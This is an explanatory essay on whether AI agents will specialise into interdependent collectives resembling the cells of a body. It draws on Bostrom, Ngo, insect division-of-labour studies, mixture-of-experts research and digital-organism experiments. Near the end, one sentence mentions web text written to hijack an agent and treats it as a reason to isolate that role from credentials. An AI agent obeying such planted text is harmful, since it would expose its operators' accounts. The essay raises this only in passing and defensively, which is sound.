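# Will advanced AI systems form specialised, interdependent collectives, and how fast?

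## The claim and the background it needs

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that work on a task together. Developers already build such systems for programming, research and office work. One program splits up a job, several others do the parts, and another may check the result. Some writers on AI expect the members of these groups to specialise over time until none of them can work alone, while the group takes over the abilities its members have lost. They usually compare the members to the cells of an animal's body, whose distant ancestors lived on their own.

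### Models, copies and agents

Most current AI systems are built on a large language model ("model" for short), a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words, and developers count tokens to measure what a model costs to run.

A model's responses depend on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. The weights are stored in a file, so an operator can load them on a thousand machines and run a thousand copies at once, all starting with identical skills. The copies differ in their context, which is the text and data that a running model can see, including its instructions. A copy reviewing a contract and a copy fixing a software bug will behave like members of different professions, even though their weights are identical.

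A bare model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop where it decides what to do next, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and reads the results. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the pieces to other agents and combines what they send back. A group's coordination cost is the work it puts into splitting tasks, passing information, checking it and repairing mistakes. For example, if ten agents each write a 2,000-token summary, the orchestrator has to read 20,000 tokens before it can start writing, and it may then find that two of the summaries contradict each other.

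### How cells divide the work of a body

A human body grows from one fertilised egg, and nearly every cell in it inherits the same genome, the full set of genes. The cells come to look and behave differently because each type uses a different selection of those genes, a process called differentiation. A liver cell makes blood proteins and breaks down toxins. A neuron carries signals and, in most cases, never divides again. A developing red blood cell fills itself with haemoglobin and then ejects its nucleus, along with the genes inside. Most body cells cannot feed, repair and reproduce themselves alone, as a bacterium must. They rely on other tissues for food, oxygen and defence, and they die outside the body unless a laboratory supplies what they are missing. The arrangement sometimes fails, as in cancer, when a line of cells goes back to multiplying independently and harms the body.

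Bodies arose through a larger change that evolutionary biologists call a transition in individuality, in which formerly independent units become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole.

### The claim in full

Applied to AI, the argument starts from a peculiarity of human minds. Each one is self-sufficient, or "autarkic", the economists' word for a country that does without trade. A single human mind can perceive, remember, learn, plan and want things. Human ancestors needed all these abilities in each mind because they had to survive without libraries or networks, and because brains can exchange information only through slow channels such as speech and gesture. AI minds come into a world that already has fast networks, and operators can copy and modify these minds cheaply. So the reasons for putting every ability in each mind may not apply to AI.

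Proponents conclude from this that individual AI minds will specialise and lose the ability to keep themselves running and pursue goals alone, while the whole they form will gain that ability, as animals did when their cells lost it. Each mind would keep the skill it is good at but give up control over resources, its own goals and changes to its own weights. Proponents also argue that a civilisation with a large store of solved problems needs few minds able to work everything out from scratch, and that communication takes few resources, which makes it easier to deal with outside specialists.

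The argument starts from strong assumptions. There are many AI minds, and no single agent or handful of agents has already absorbed the rest. Computing power, storage and, above all, bandwidth (the amount of information that can pass between minds each second) have grown enormously. The minds send internal states to one another directly instead of putting them into words, they load pieces of one another, and they can merge. Even so, they stay partly distinct and have not drifted towards a single type.

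The claim depends mostly on bandwidth, meaning how much information AI systems can pass to each other. A model holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. When it writes a message, it compresses them into a few tokens, from which the reader can reconstruct only part of the original. Proponents expect AI systems to exchange the numbers directly, arguing that different models tend to develop similar internal representations. Most agents in use today still exchange text. Direct exchange should be easiest between copies of one model, because their internal states already share a format, but those copies also start out most alike and so have the furthest to go to specialise.

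The assumptions also exclude some alternatives, such as one system pulling far ahead of all others early on. In that case, the argument gives no reason to expect a society of specialists, although the system might still create specialists inside itself. If only the speed of light limits how large a collective can be, one that tolerates an hour's delay between its centre and its edge could eventually reach from the Sun to beyond Jupiter. This kind of extrapolation is speculative, as its proponents acknowledge, but the nearer-term claim about what happens to agents that work in groups does not depend on it.

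### Earlier versions

The idea is older than language models. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a scenario called "The Mindless Outsourcers", which begins with uploads, human minds that run on computers. Researchers learn to isolate individual faculties, called modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which creates pressure to standardise. Some modules earn their income by translating between standards. Uploads start to rent arithmetic from one supplier and language skills from another, and eventually they hire executive modules to run their personal affairs. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are gradually outcompeted.

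Bostrom raised this as a possibility, not a prediction, to shake the confidence that evolution leads somewhere good. He worried that such an economy might contain nobody conscious to enjoy its wealth. For the question of specialisation, his caveat matters more. He allowed that a mathematics module might have to be tailored to the language module, and both to the executive module, before the three could work well together. Standardisation would then be almost unworkable, and the most efficient bundle of abilities might stay about as large as a human mind. He saw no compelling reason to be confident of that, since human minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurology. But he offered no evidence against it, and in 2004 there was hardly any.

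The same paper supplies the term "singleton", which later discussions rely on, for a world order with only one independent decision-making power at its highest level. In Bostrom's usage, a singleton can be a superintelligent machine, a world government or a stable alliance, and it can contain many kinds of agent. Whether there will be one power is therefore a separate question from whether there will be one kind of agent.

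*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) is about groups of artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are roughly AI systems with a person's breadth of ability. Anyone who trains one AGI will have strong reasons to copy it many times, and copies that produce new knowledge will work more efficiently if they share it. Ngo calls the resulting group a collective AGI. Ngo distinguishes it from a single AGI whose modules are trained together as one system, and from a network of AI services, each trained for its own tasks. The members of a collective AGI are fairly alike, and each is generally intelligent, so any of them can fill several roles.

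Ngo's collective is therefore almost the opposite of a body, because its members cooperate and share knowledge without having lost anything. The essay also gives a reason why tight integration might win anyway, which is that modules optimised together by developers fit one another closely. In its example, this is why a human with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together. Separate members fit together less well, but they can redesign their rules for cooperating, which is much easier than redesigning a brain. They are also harder to train as a group. When one agent begins to learn a new skill, it may disrupt the others, which lowers the shared reward and trains the learner to stop trying. A collective whose members learned their roles this way could get stuck before it developed a useful division of labour.

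By late 2025, proponents of the body analogy had made the difficulty of coordination central to their argument. They argued that empires stop growing largely because rulers must rely on generals and tax collectors who have their own interests. An AI could instead send out a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. If that removes the limit on size, much larger minds become possible, and narrow specialists can survive inside them.

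### Three other ways it could go

Even if AI agents come to work mostly in groups, those groups may not become anything like bodies. Three other outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | What the agents are like | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| One generalist agent | One agent does the whole range of tasks, if necessary by running copies of itself | General ability improves so quickly that narrow training or narrow design gains little |
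| Many self-sufficient agents | Each can keep itself running and pursue its goals alone, and cooperates when that pays | Coordination stays costly, or agents cannot trust one another enough to give up abilities |
| Loose teams that form and dissolve | Agents take on a role for one job and drop it afterwards | Jobs vary a great deal, and changing an agent's role costs almost nothing |

Loose teams have a counterpart in biology too. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* spends most of its life as separate amoebae that feed on bacteria in the soil. When food runs out, many thousands of them crawl together and build a stalk with a ball of spores on top. Roughly a fifth of the cells die to form the stalk. The spores disperse, and those that land in a suitable place become separate amoebae again. Some proponents of the claim accept that AI minds might settle into a similar cycle of joining and separating,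 and never integrate further.

The boundaries between these outcomes are not sharp. A generalist that runs ten thousand copies of itself, each with narrow instructions, looks from outside much like a collective of specialists. Donald Hobson, in a comment on Ngo's essay, doubted that the distinction between one AI and many is a real one, and suggested some ways to sharpen it. One is to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers. If both sides keep pursuing goals, each was already an agent. Parts that depend on each other as a body's organs do would fail this test, because a cut in the wrong place would leave pieces that could do little or nothing. Hobson also listed degrees of sameness between AI systems, from exact duplicates, through systems with the same weights but different memories, to systems with different architectures. How similar two systems are does not determine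 whether they depend on each other. A person's liver cells and neurons have almost the same genome but would die without each other, while two agents from rival companies might share nothing and each work well alone.

### Four premises and a question of speed

The claim combines several statements that can be true or false separately.

1. *Specialising raises output.* Agents that each do a narrow range of tasks must together produce more, or produce it more cheaply, than the same resources would as generalists. People gain from practice at one trade partly because a lifetime is short. A model that can learn many trades in one training run may gain much less.
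2. *The gain exceeds the coordination cost.* A specialist that is five per cent better at its task is no bargain if finding it, briefing it and checking its work eats up ten per cent of the budget.
3. *The parts come to depend on one another.* Division of labour alone does not bring this about. A film crew is highly specialised, and on Monday every member can take a job somewhere else. The claim requires obligate dependence, a state in which a part can no longer function outside the whole.
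4. *Conflict between the parts stays low.* Members that pursue ends of their own, as cancer cells in effect do, can break up a collective or keep it from forming. Bodies hold such conflict down, and a collective of AI agents would need some equivalent.

The full claim needs all four, which makes it less likely than any one of them. If each had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 24 per cent. But they are not independent, and the same development can make some more likely and others less likely. Fast communication should lower coordination costs and help agents monitor one another. It should also make partners easier to replace, and an agent with many possible partners does not depend on any particular one.

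How fast this could happen depends on what has to change. An operator can turn a generalist into a temporary specialist in seconds by writing new instructions into its context, and can undo the change just as quickly. Changing an agent's weights requires training, which takes longer and costs more. If the training weakens skills outside the agent's speciality, restoring them costs money too. Agents may also come to depend on tools, permissions and computers that only the collective controls, and these change only as fast as companies can reorganise and build facilities.

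## What counts as specialisation in an AI system

A specialist is an agent that does a narrow range of tasks. People usually become specialists through years of training, and their specialisation lasts. An AI agent may be a specialist only for the length of one job, so a forecast that AI agents will specialise means little unless it specifies what makes the agents differ and how hard those differences are to reverse.

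### Four levels of difference

Agents can differ in their instructions and context, their tools and permissions, their weights, and the hardware they run on or its location.

Context is the shallowest level of specialisation. A difference in context lasts as long as the text stays there, which is often one job. An operator can undo it by clearing the text and paying for the model to read something else. Context can become more valuable with time, for example when an agent keeps notes on one client for a year, but a second copy of the agent can load those notes and have the same experience within minutes.

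Tools and permissions determine what an agent can do with its skills. Two copies of an agent may both know how to pay an invoice, while only one has access to the bank account. This difference lasts until somebody changes the access rights. Changing them takes minutes, but deciding to change them can take much longer, since a company has good reasons to limit who can move its money.

Training produces differences in weights that persist through restarts and appear in every copy of the model. If the developer kept the weights from before the model specialised, the operator can undo the specialisation immediately by reloading them, which no organism can do. Recovering the old skills while keeping the new one takes more training. A model trained only on narrow data has no generalist version to restore.

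Hardware and location matter because they limit what an agent can sense, how quickly it can react and how large a model it can run. An agent on a chip inside a robot has a camera and an arm, but perhaps not enough memory for a large model. Moving its weights to a data centre is quick if a machine is free there, but building a new robot or data centre takes months or years. Location can also create differences between workers that are otherwise alike. Most models of ant colonies assume that every ant can come across every task. *Ants in a Labyrinth* (Richardson, Christensen and colleagues, 2011) instead gave simulated ants positions in space. Even in one dimension, they settled into a spatial pattern in which activity was very unequal.

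Copies of a model that differ only in context resemble the cells of one body, which share a genome. However, a copy can change roles between two messages, while most mature cells keep their type for life. Biologists can turn a skin cell back into something like an embryonic cell, but the procedure takes weeks and fails in most of the cells they treat.

### Specialisation and parallel work

Suppose a publisher runs 40 copies of a model to translate a 40-chapter book, one chapter each. This is parallel work, because every copy does the same kind of task. Using more copies gets the book finished sooner, but no copy has a narrower role than the others. If the publisher instead has some copies translate, some check the legal terms and some prepare the pages for print, and keeps them in those roles, the group has a division of labour.

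Biologists use a similar criterion. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* defines division of labour by two properties, which are that each individual is consistent in the tasks it chooses and that individuals differ from one another. The 40 translators have only the first property, and a loose team whose members swap roles for every job has only the second, because its members do different tasks at any moment but don't keep to them.

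Even for insects, researchers disagree about how consistently an individual must keep to one task to count as specialised. *Group size and labour demands determine division of labour* describes one extreme, in which some species have sterile castes whose members have different bodies and keep one function for life. Honeybee workers change tasks as they age. In *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, Gordon (2015) objects to the phrase "division of labour" for insect colonies because she sees little evidence that individuals persistently specialise. She prefers "task allocation", a process in which workers take up tasks through their interactions with one another and their surroundings. By that standard, a group of AI agents has task allocation but no lasting specialists if an orchestrator reassigns the agents for every job.

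A short observation can make a temporary division of labour look permanent. In *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour*, Ramesh and Taborsky (2026) filmed eleven groups of a cooperative fish from Lake Tanganyika that had two jobs to do, digging sand away from a shelter and driving off an egg predator. Within a 15-minute trial, fish of a given size rarely changed jobs. But over three trials at least a week apart, most groups had no stable link between size and job. The fish did little work in general (in seven of the 33 trials none of them did either job), so the result is weak evidence about the species.

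### Measuring the division of labour

*Normalized mutual entropy in biology* (Gorelick, Bertram and colleagues, 2004) proposed a numerical index for this comparison. It uses a table with a row for each individual and a column for each task, where each cell holds the share of the group's work that the individual did on that task. The index measures how much knowing the individual helps in guessing the task. *Multi-Way Multi-Group Segregation and Diversity Indices* (Gorelick and Bertram, 2010) explains the idea with a university. The more unevenly men and women are spread across departments, the better one can guess a person's sex from their department.

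The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If tasks occur with probabilities *p*, their entropy *H* is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the tasks. Two equally common tasks have an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. The mutual information *I* between agent and task is the uncertainty about the task that disappears once the observer knows which agent is working. The index is

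*I*(agent; task) / *H*(task).

Two equally active agents, A and B, share two tasks, coding and testing. A spends 90% of its time coding and 10% testing, and B does the reverse. Each task takes up half the total work, so *H*(task) is 1 bit. Once the observer knows which agent is working, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Knowing the agent therefore removes about 0.53 of the original 1 bit, and the index is 0.53. If each agent did only its own task, the index would be 1. If both split their time evenly, knowing the agent would not help, and the index would be 0. The index falls quickly as agents move away from full specialisation, so spending just 10% of their time on the other task lowers it from 1 to 0.53.

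Several choices affect the score, and some of them matter more for AI than for animals.

One choice is the divisor. Ramesh and Taborsky use the geometric mean of the entropy of tasks and the entropy of workers, which also takes account of how well the task predicts the worker. Suppose a group has ten equally active agents, five that only code and five that only test. Dividing by the entropy of tasks gives 1, because every agent is a full specialist. Dividing by the geometric mean gives about 0.55, because knowing the task still leaves five possible agents. With a thousand agents split the same way, it gives about 0.32, although each agent is just as specialised. Since AI agents are easy to copy and their groups can be large, the entropy of tasks is the better divisor for measuring how narrow the agents are. With either divisor, the index is undefined if the group does only one kind of task,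 as the 40 translators do.

The index also depends on the period of observation. If A codes and B tests on Monday, and they swap on Tuesday, the index is 1 on each day but 0 for both days together. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance*, a study of bees, calculates it both for single days and for several days pooled, and AI researchers would benefit from doing the same. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* uses a different index, taken from earlier work by Duarte and colleagues, which compares how often a worker repeats its previous task with how often it would do so by chance. If A and B each do 100 tasks a day, they repeat the previous task almost every time, and this index is 0.99 even over both days. It measures whether workers avoid switching, so it is useful for estimating switching costs but is a poor measure of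 lasting roles.

Very short working lives cause a different problem, because an individual seen doing one task once looks like a perfect specialist. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasps, leaves out foragers with fewer than five observed loads. A minimum like this may not help with AI agents, because an orchestrator can start a copy for one task and then delete it. Such a copy does only one thing in its whole existence, so a group of them automatically scores 1.

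The solution is to decide what counts as an agent and calculate the index separately for each level. The table shows the results for teams with two equally common tasks, writing code and reviewing it.

| Team | Index if each copy counts as an agent | Index if each set of weights counts as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model, one for each task | 1 | 0 |
| Two separately trained models, one for each task | 1 | 1 |
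| Two separately trained models that both split their time evenly | 0 | 0 |

### Reviewers, small models and planners

A copy instructed to act as a reviewer falls under the first row of the table, as a specialist by context and a generalist by weights. Calling it a specialist is reasonable as long as nobody concludes that it cannot write code.

A harder case is a service that sends easy questions to a small, cheap model and difficult ones to a large model. The models have different weights and do different work, which suggests specialisation at a deep level, but the index depends on how the observer divides up the tasks. If the tasks are "easy questions" and "difficult questions", the index is 1. If they are law, medicine and programming, and each subject has the same mix of easy and difficult questions, it is 0. The dependence between the models is also lopsided. The large model could still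 answer everything, at a higher price, while the small one would fail on the difficult questions.

A system can also divide agency itself among its parts. An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and some means of acting, and different parts can provide these. When a driver follows a navigation app, the driver chooses the destination and steers, while the app plans the route. In an AI system, a text file might hold the goal, one model might summarise incoming information, a second might propose plans, and a third, with the necessary permissions, might carry them out. Ordinary software passes the information between them. The system as a whole behaves like an agent, though possibly none of its parts is one.

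This comes closer than the other cases to what proponents of the body analogy expect, since the parts lack goals or control of their own. How deep the division goes still depends on the level at which the parts are specialised. If the planner is a general model instructed to propose plans and take no action, a developer can turn it into a complete agent by changing a sentence and connecting some tools. Hobson's test of cutting every cable would not detect this, because right after the cut neither the planner nor the actor would achieve much, even if both were generalists with narrow instructions. The tester has to allow time for somebody to give each part new instructions and tools, and then check whether that part can do the whole job.

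### Experts inside a single model

Many large language models have a design called mixture of experts, a name that suggests specialisation is already standard in AI. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary model, each layer contains one large network that processes every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers instead contain a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a router that assigns tokens to them. The router calculates a probability for each expert from the token's current internal representation. Only the few experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities. Each of these layers has its own experts and router. The open model gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32 experts per token in each layer, and the research model OLMoE uses 8 of 64. The design lets developers store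 a great deal in a model without running all of it for every token.

The experts mostly do not specialise by profession or subject. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) found no obvious pattern by topic. Scientific papers written in LaTeX (a typesetting language), biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to nearly the same mix of experts, and only a set of mathematics problems differed slightly. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the text each expert affected most. They concluded that experts perform small, specific operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

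*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that experts are only partly specialised by subject. The 20 text features that best predicted each expert's use fell into about 11 clusters of meaning on average, compared with one if each expert had a single subject and about 17 if features were assigned at random. One expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices. *RouterInterp* suggests two reasons. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Developers also usually penalise uneven use of the experts, because training otherwise tends to rely on a few of them. When a training batch covers few subjects, that penalty spreads each subject's text across many experts.

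The two accounts conflict, partly because their tests differed. Herbst and colleagues' method produced descriptions that predicted expert use well in their own test, where half the examples were positive. Lasy and colleagues used a stricter test, with 15% positive examples, and found that this method did worse than their own. Neither study found experts that correspond to broad domains.

Different domains do rely on largely different neurons (the single units that make up an expert) in these models, but those neurons are not confined to separate experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to text from each domain in six models. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. The neurons for one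 domain were spread unevenly across experts that also served other domains, and the router somewhat favoured experts with many neurons for the domain being processed.

Developers can make experts specialise more clearly by designing or training for it. According to the survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), routing whole passages instead of single tokens typically groups experts by topic. *Self-MoE* (2024) combined experts that had each specialised in a domain beforehand, and its router sent coding tasks mainly to the coding expert. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) added a term to the training objective that rewards matching tasks to experts. Each task then went mostly to one expert, whereas ordinary training had spread it over many, but accuracy stayed about the same.

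An expert of this kind handles tokens (fragments of text) for one layer and has no loop, tools or context of its own, so it is not an agent. A mixture-of-experts model is therefore a single model with internal specialisation, and the popularity of such models is poor evidence that agents will form collectives. They are better evidence about dependence. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) removed all but the experts most relevant to a subject. A standard model lost about 10 percentage points on exam questions when it kept a quarter of its experts, and 15 points when it kept an eighth. These are large losses, since the full model had scored only about 42% on one of the two exams, where guessing gives 25%. They then trained a model in which all the tokens of a document had to share a limited pool of experts. This model lost only about 1 and 3 points under the same cuts, though with all its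 experts it scored slightly below the standard model on four of five test suites.

This is consistent with Ngo's argument that modules fit one another closely when developers optimise them together. In the standard model, the experts came to depend on one another because developers trained them as one system, although nobody intended this. A fairly simple change to the training removed most of this dependence, but the remaining experts still needed the rest of the network.

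### What each level would mean for the forecast

If AI agents specialise only by context, they will become like cells only in a weak sense. Future systems may then have thousands of agents with narrow roles, all running on a few general models that can take any role at short notice. That outcome is compatible with a single generalist agent running copies of itself, and with loose teams.

Specialisation by tools and permissions could make agents dependent without making them less able. Even a highly skilled agent needs the group if it cannot pay for its own computing. But this dependence would rest on the decisions of whoever controls the access, who could reverse them. Dependence on specialised hardware is harder to undo where the necessary machines are scarce or slow to build.

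Specialisation by weights is the strong form, because the agent and every copy of it lack the skills outside their specialty. It is also the most exposed to competition from general models, since developers may be able to train several specialists' skills into one model. A specialist with narrow weights is irreplaceable only if no generalist is available to take over. Evidence for the strong form would have to include both a high index by weights over a long period and agents that fail at the whole job even with suitable instructions and tools.

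## When dividing the work pays

A group of specialised agents does not always produce more than a group of generalists, though among human workers it often does. Adam Smith explained why in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (Goldsby, 2011) lists the three gains he described: people get better at a task by repeating it, they lose less time switching between tasks, and specialised work is easier to mechanise.

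### Smith's gains when copying a skill is cheap

Each person needs years of practice to learn a trade, so a town does better if ten people learn one trade each than if all ten learn a little of every trade. But an operator can copy a model's skill in minutes. Training a model for longer on a task usually still improves it, but every copy gets the improvement. Most models also don't change their weights while they work, so an agent that has fixed a thousand bugs is no better at the next one unless it kept notes or a developer used its records for training.

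Even among animals, practice doesn't always make specialists better than generalists. In 2008 the biologist Anna Dornhaus compared ants at four tasks and found no link between how specialised a worker was and how much work she did in a given time. One possible reason is that generalists also get enough practice to come close to their best. The wasp study, *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, reports the opposite of the gain Smith described.

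In 1983 the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that the return on learning a skill rises with how much the skill is used, because the cost of learning it stays the same. A surgeon who operates five days a week gets five times as much use from her training as one who operates one day a week and runs a shop on the other four.

For AI, the return on training a skill depends on how much all the copies together use it. Suppose extra training in reading X-rays costs $100,000 and saves 10 cents per image. It pays for itself after a million images, whether one copy reads them all or a thousand copies read a thousand each in between other jobs. Rosen's point is therefore a reason to train models for tasks in heavy demand, but not a reason for any copy to stick to one task. Sticking to one task would make sense if the training made the model worse at other work or more expensive to run.

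Smith's second gain, less switching, also applies to AI agents, but in a different form. An agent that changes jobs uses tokens to read new instructions and documents, and the old text takes up room in its context and may mislead it. The operator can avoid the old text by starting a fresh copy for each job, but still has to pay for that copy to read the new material.

The third gain, better tools, is weaker when the tools are software. If an agent that does one task all day writes a program to speed it up, every other copy of that agent can use the program too. Scarce equipment can't be shared so freely, so a laboratory with one electron microscope gains little from letting forty agents operate it.

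### How identical copies come to differ

Economists usually explain trade by comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do that task than its partner would. Two identical copies of an AI system give up the same amount, so at first neither has a comparative advantage in anything.

Small differences that arise later between near-identical individuals can be enough for them to divide their work. TheScienceBreaker's *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants* describes experiments in which such ants did so in very small groups. Larger groups also worked better than small ones, which often left their young unattended, while larger colonies almost never did.

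Copies of a model can differ in what they have already read. Suppose two copies have to work on two software projects. Each copy can process 200,000 tokens before it has to start afresh, and understanding one project takes 80,000. If each copy takes one project, it has 120,000 tokens left for work on that project. If both copies work on both projects, each uses 160,000 tokens for reading and has 20,000 left per project, so each project gets 40,000 tokens of work in total. Specialising therefore triples the tokens available for work, even though the copies started out identical.

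Now suppose somebody has condensed each project's documents into 10,000 tokens of notes that are just as useful. Two specialists can then put 190,000 tokens of work into each project, compared with 180,000 for two generalists, so the advantage of specialising falls from 200 per cent to about 6 per cent. Someone has to write the notes first, and notes leave things out, so the advantage would lie between those two figures. But anything that makes experience easier to pass on reduces the gain from keeping a copy in one role.

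### Accelerating returns

Earlier theory in evolutionary biology, including work by Richard Michod in 2006, set accelerating returns as a general condition for specialisation to be favoured, according to Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021, *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*). Returns accelerate when doubling the effort put into a task more than doubles the result. Kramer and Kümmerli (2021, *Losing out to improve group fitness*) connect this condition to Smith's remarks on the dexterity of workers.

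In a small model, two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two essential tasks. An agent that puts effort *e* into a task adds *e*^*a* to that task's total. The group's output is the product of the two totals, so it is zero if either task gets no effort.

- Generalists put 0.5 into each task. Each total is 2 × 0.5^*a*, and the output is 4 × 0.5^(2*a*), which equals 4^(1−*a*).
- Specialists put all their effort into different tasks. Both totals are 1, so the output is 1 for any value of *a*.

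| Returns to effort | Both split 50/50 | Each puts 90% into a different task | Full specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (*a* = 2) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Proportional (*a* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diminishing (*a* = 0.5) | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |

When *a* is 2, doubling the effort quadruples the return, and specialists make four times as much as generalists. When *a* is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the return by only 41 per cent, and generalists make twice as much as specialists.

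The specialists also have to choose different tasks, because the output is 0 if both choose the same one. Two specialists who chose at random would make 0.5 on average and would beat generalists only if *a* were above 1.5. If agents can agree on who does what, specialising pays with much weaker acceleration.

Cooper and colleagues describe two common causes of accelerating returns. One is that some tasks take a lot of initial effort before they yield any benefit. In the volvocine algae, for example, a cell has to grow to the size of a daughter colony before it can reproduce. The other is that some tasks interfere with each other. Cyanobacteria use enzymes to turn nitrogen from the air into a usable form, but photosynthesis releases oxygen, which breaks these enzymes down.

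AI agents have counterparts to both. Reading a project before fixing anything in it is upfront work. Writing and checking may mix badly, because an agent that has reasoned its way to a mistake still has the faulty reasoning in its context when it checks the result, while a fresh copy does not. Both are reasons to split tasks between separate contexts, which can all use the same weights.

Training tends to have the opposite pattern, since each doubling of the training on one skill usually improves it by less than the doubling before. If skills don't interfere with one another, these diminishing returns favour spreading training over many of them. So the condition seems easier to meet when systems specialise through their context than when they specialise through their weights, although tasks that interfere with one another in training could reverse this.

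### Other routes to specialisation

Accelerating returns are not the only route. Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner (2012), in *Evolution of functional specialization and division of labor*, developed a more general analysis, which Cooper and colleagues applied to groups whose members both help one another and reproduce. They start with a group in which everyone helps equally. Some members, the helpers, then change how much they help by a small amount Δ*h*, and the others, the reproductives, by Δ*r*. The fitness of the group, *W*, changes by approximately

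*W*ₕΔ*h* + *W*ᵣΔ*r* + ½*W*ₕₕΔ*h*² + ½*W*ᵣᵣΔ*r*² + *W*ₕᵣΔ*h*Δ*r*.

*W*ₕ and *W*ᵣ measure how much fitness changes when only the helpers or only the reproductives make a small change. *W*ₕₕ and *W*ᵣᵣ measure whether those effects grow or shrink as the change gets larger. *W*ₕᵣ measures how much a change by one set of members alters the value of a change by the other. Specialising raises fitness if the whole sum is positive.

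Accelerating returns make *W*ₕₕ or *W*ᵣᵣ positive. If members already differ in what they do well, *W*ₕ or *W*ᵣ can be non-zero, and specialising can be worthwhile even with diminishing returns. Such differences probably matter more for AI agents from different companies than for copies of one model.

The remaining way to benefit from specialising depends on *W*ₕᵣ. Specialising can be beneficial despite diminishing returns if the extra help goes mainly to the members that reproduce most. Yanni and colleagues found this effect in groups where each cell shares only with its direct neighbours, as in a filament. Cooper and colleagues later showed that it depends on a mechanism for deciding which cell takes which role. That mechanism has to evolve before the division of labour or together with it, which may have made this kind of specialisation rare in nature. AI groups can have such a mechanism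 from the start, because an orchestrator can assign roles in one sentence. They would still need a task in which the help goes where it is most productive.

### What happens when switching is expensive

Specialists can also have the advantage because they avoid switching between tasks. If an agent doing both tasks in the two-task model loses a fraction *c* of its effort to switching, the generalists' output falls to 4^(1−*a*) × (1−*c*)^(2*a*). With proportional returns, any loss puts specialists ahead. A loss of 10 per cent lowers the generalists' output from 1 to 0.81. With *a* at 0.5, generalists stay ahead until they lose half their effort to switching.

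Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012), in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, tested this on digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. The programs lived in competing groups of clones in Avida, a software platform for experiments on evolution. They earned resources by performing logical operations such as NOT and NAND, with larger rewards for harder operations. The initial set-up, described in Goldsby's dissertation, had nine limited resources, so a group collected faster if its members did a variety of tasks. A group that had collected enough founded a new group from a single program, and the new group replaced another one. The experimenters then imposed a time delay on any program that changed tasks.

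Goldsby and colleagues found that groups increasingly evolved a division of labour as the cost of switching tasks rose. The programs in a group were clones, so their roles could not depend on genetic differences. Some groups used messages to divide the work, some used the programs' positions, and some split a task into parts that different programs carried out. Under high switching costs, many programs also lost the ability to do their tasks alone. According to the BEACON Center, an American centre for evolution research, the program that solved the hardest task in one group failed at it outside the group because it relied on messages from the others.

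This is good evidence that switching costs can produce specialists, and even dependent ones, without any gain from practice. But the design also favoured specialisation by limiting resources, which rewarded variety, and by making whole groups compete and reproduce as units. Selection between groups may also apply to AI, because developers tend to keep or discard whole systems according to their results. It is less certain that AI systems will face similar switching costs, because experimenters can set these at any level, while AI developers have good reasons to reduce them.

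Other simulations give mixed results. In one set of runs in *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor*, simulated workers controlled by small neural networks could switch tasks without penalty, and the best arrangement put three quarters of the work into one task. In 19 of 20 simulations, the workers evolved to switch tasks more often than expected by chance. In *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, specialists evolved when switching took time. They sometimes also evolved when specialising had no direct benefit, if there was strong selection for an uneven spread of workers over tasks.

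There is less direct evidence from living animals. *Task switching is associated with temporal delays in Temnothorax rugatulus ants* notes that the idea had little empirical support, although its own experiments linked switching to delays. The argument for dividing work also requires those delays to be large enough to outweigh the benefits of flexibility.

Danger can also lead to tasks being separated. In another of Goldsby's experiments, one of two operations had a 25 per cent chance of killing the program that attempted it. The programs evolved to do the safe operation at an average age of 453 processing cycles and the dangerous one at 750, although their ancestor had done the dangerous one first. Losing a copy matters less for AI, because an operator can replace it. But an agent that reads unfamiliar web pages may come across text written to hijack it, so there is reason to give that job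 to a copy without access to passwords or bank accounts.

### Tasks that agents can do in parallel

Even if agents are equally skilled and lose nothing by switching tasks, specialising can help when they would otherwise get in one another's way. In a kitchen with one stove, a second cook who makes whole meals spends much of the time waiting, and would do better to fetch ingredients and serve. With two stoves, both cooks can make whole meals without waiting for each other.

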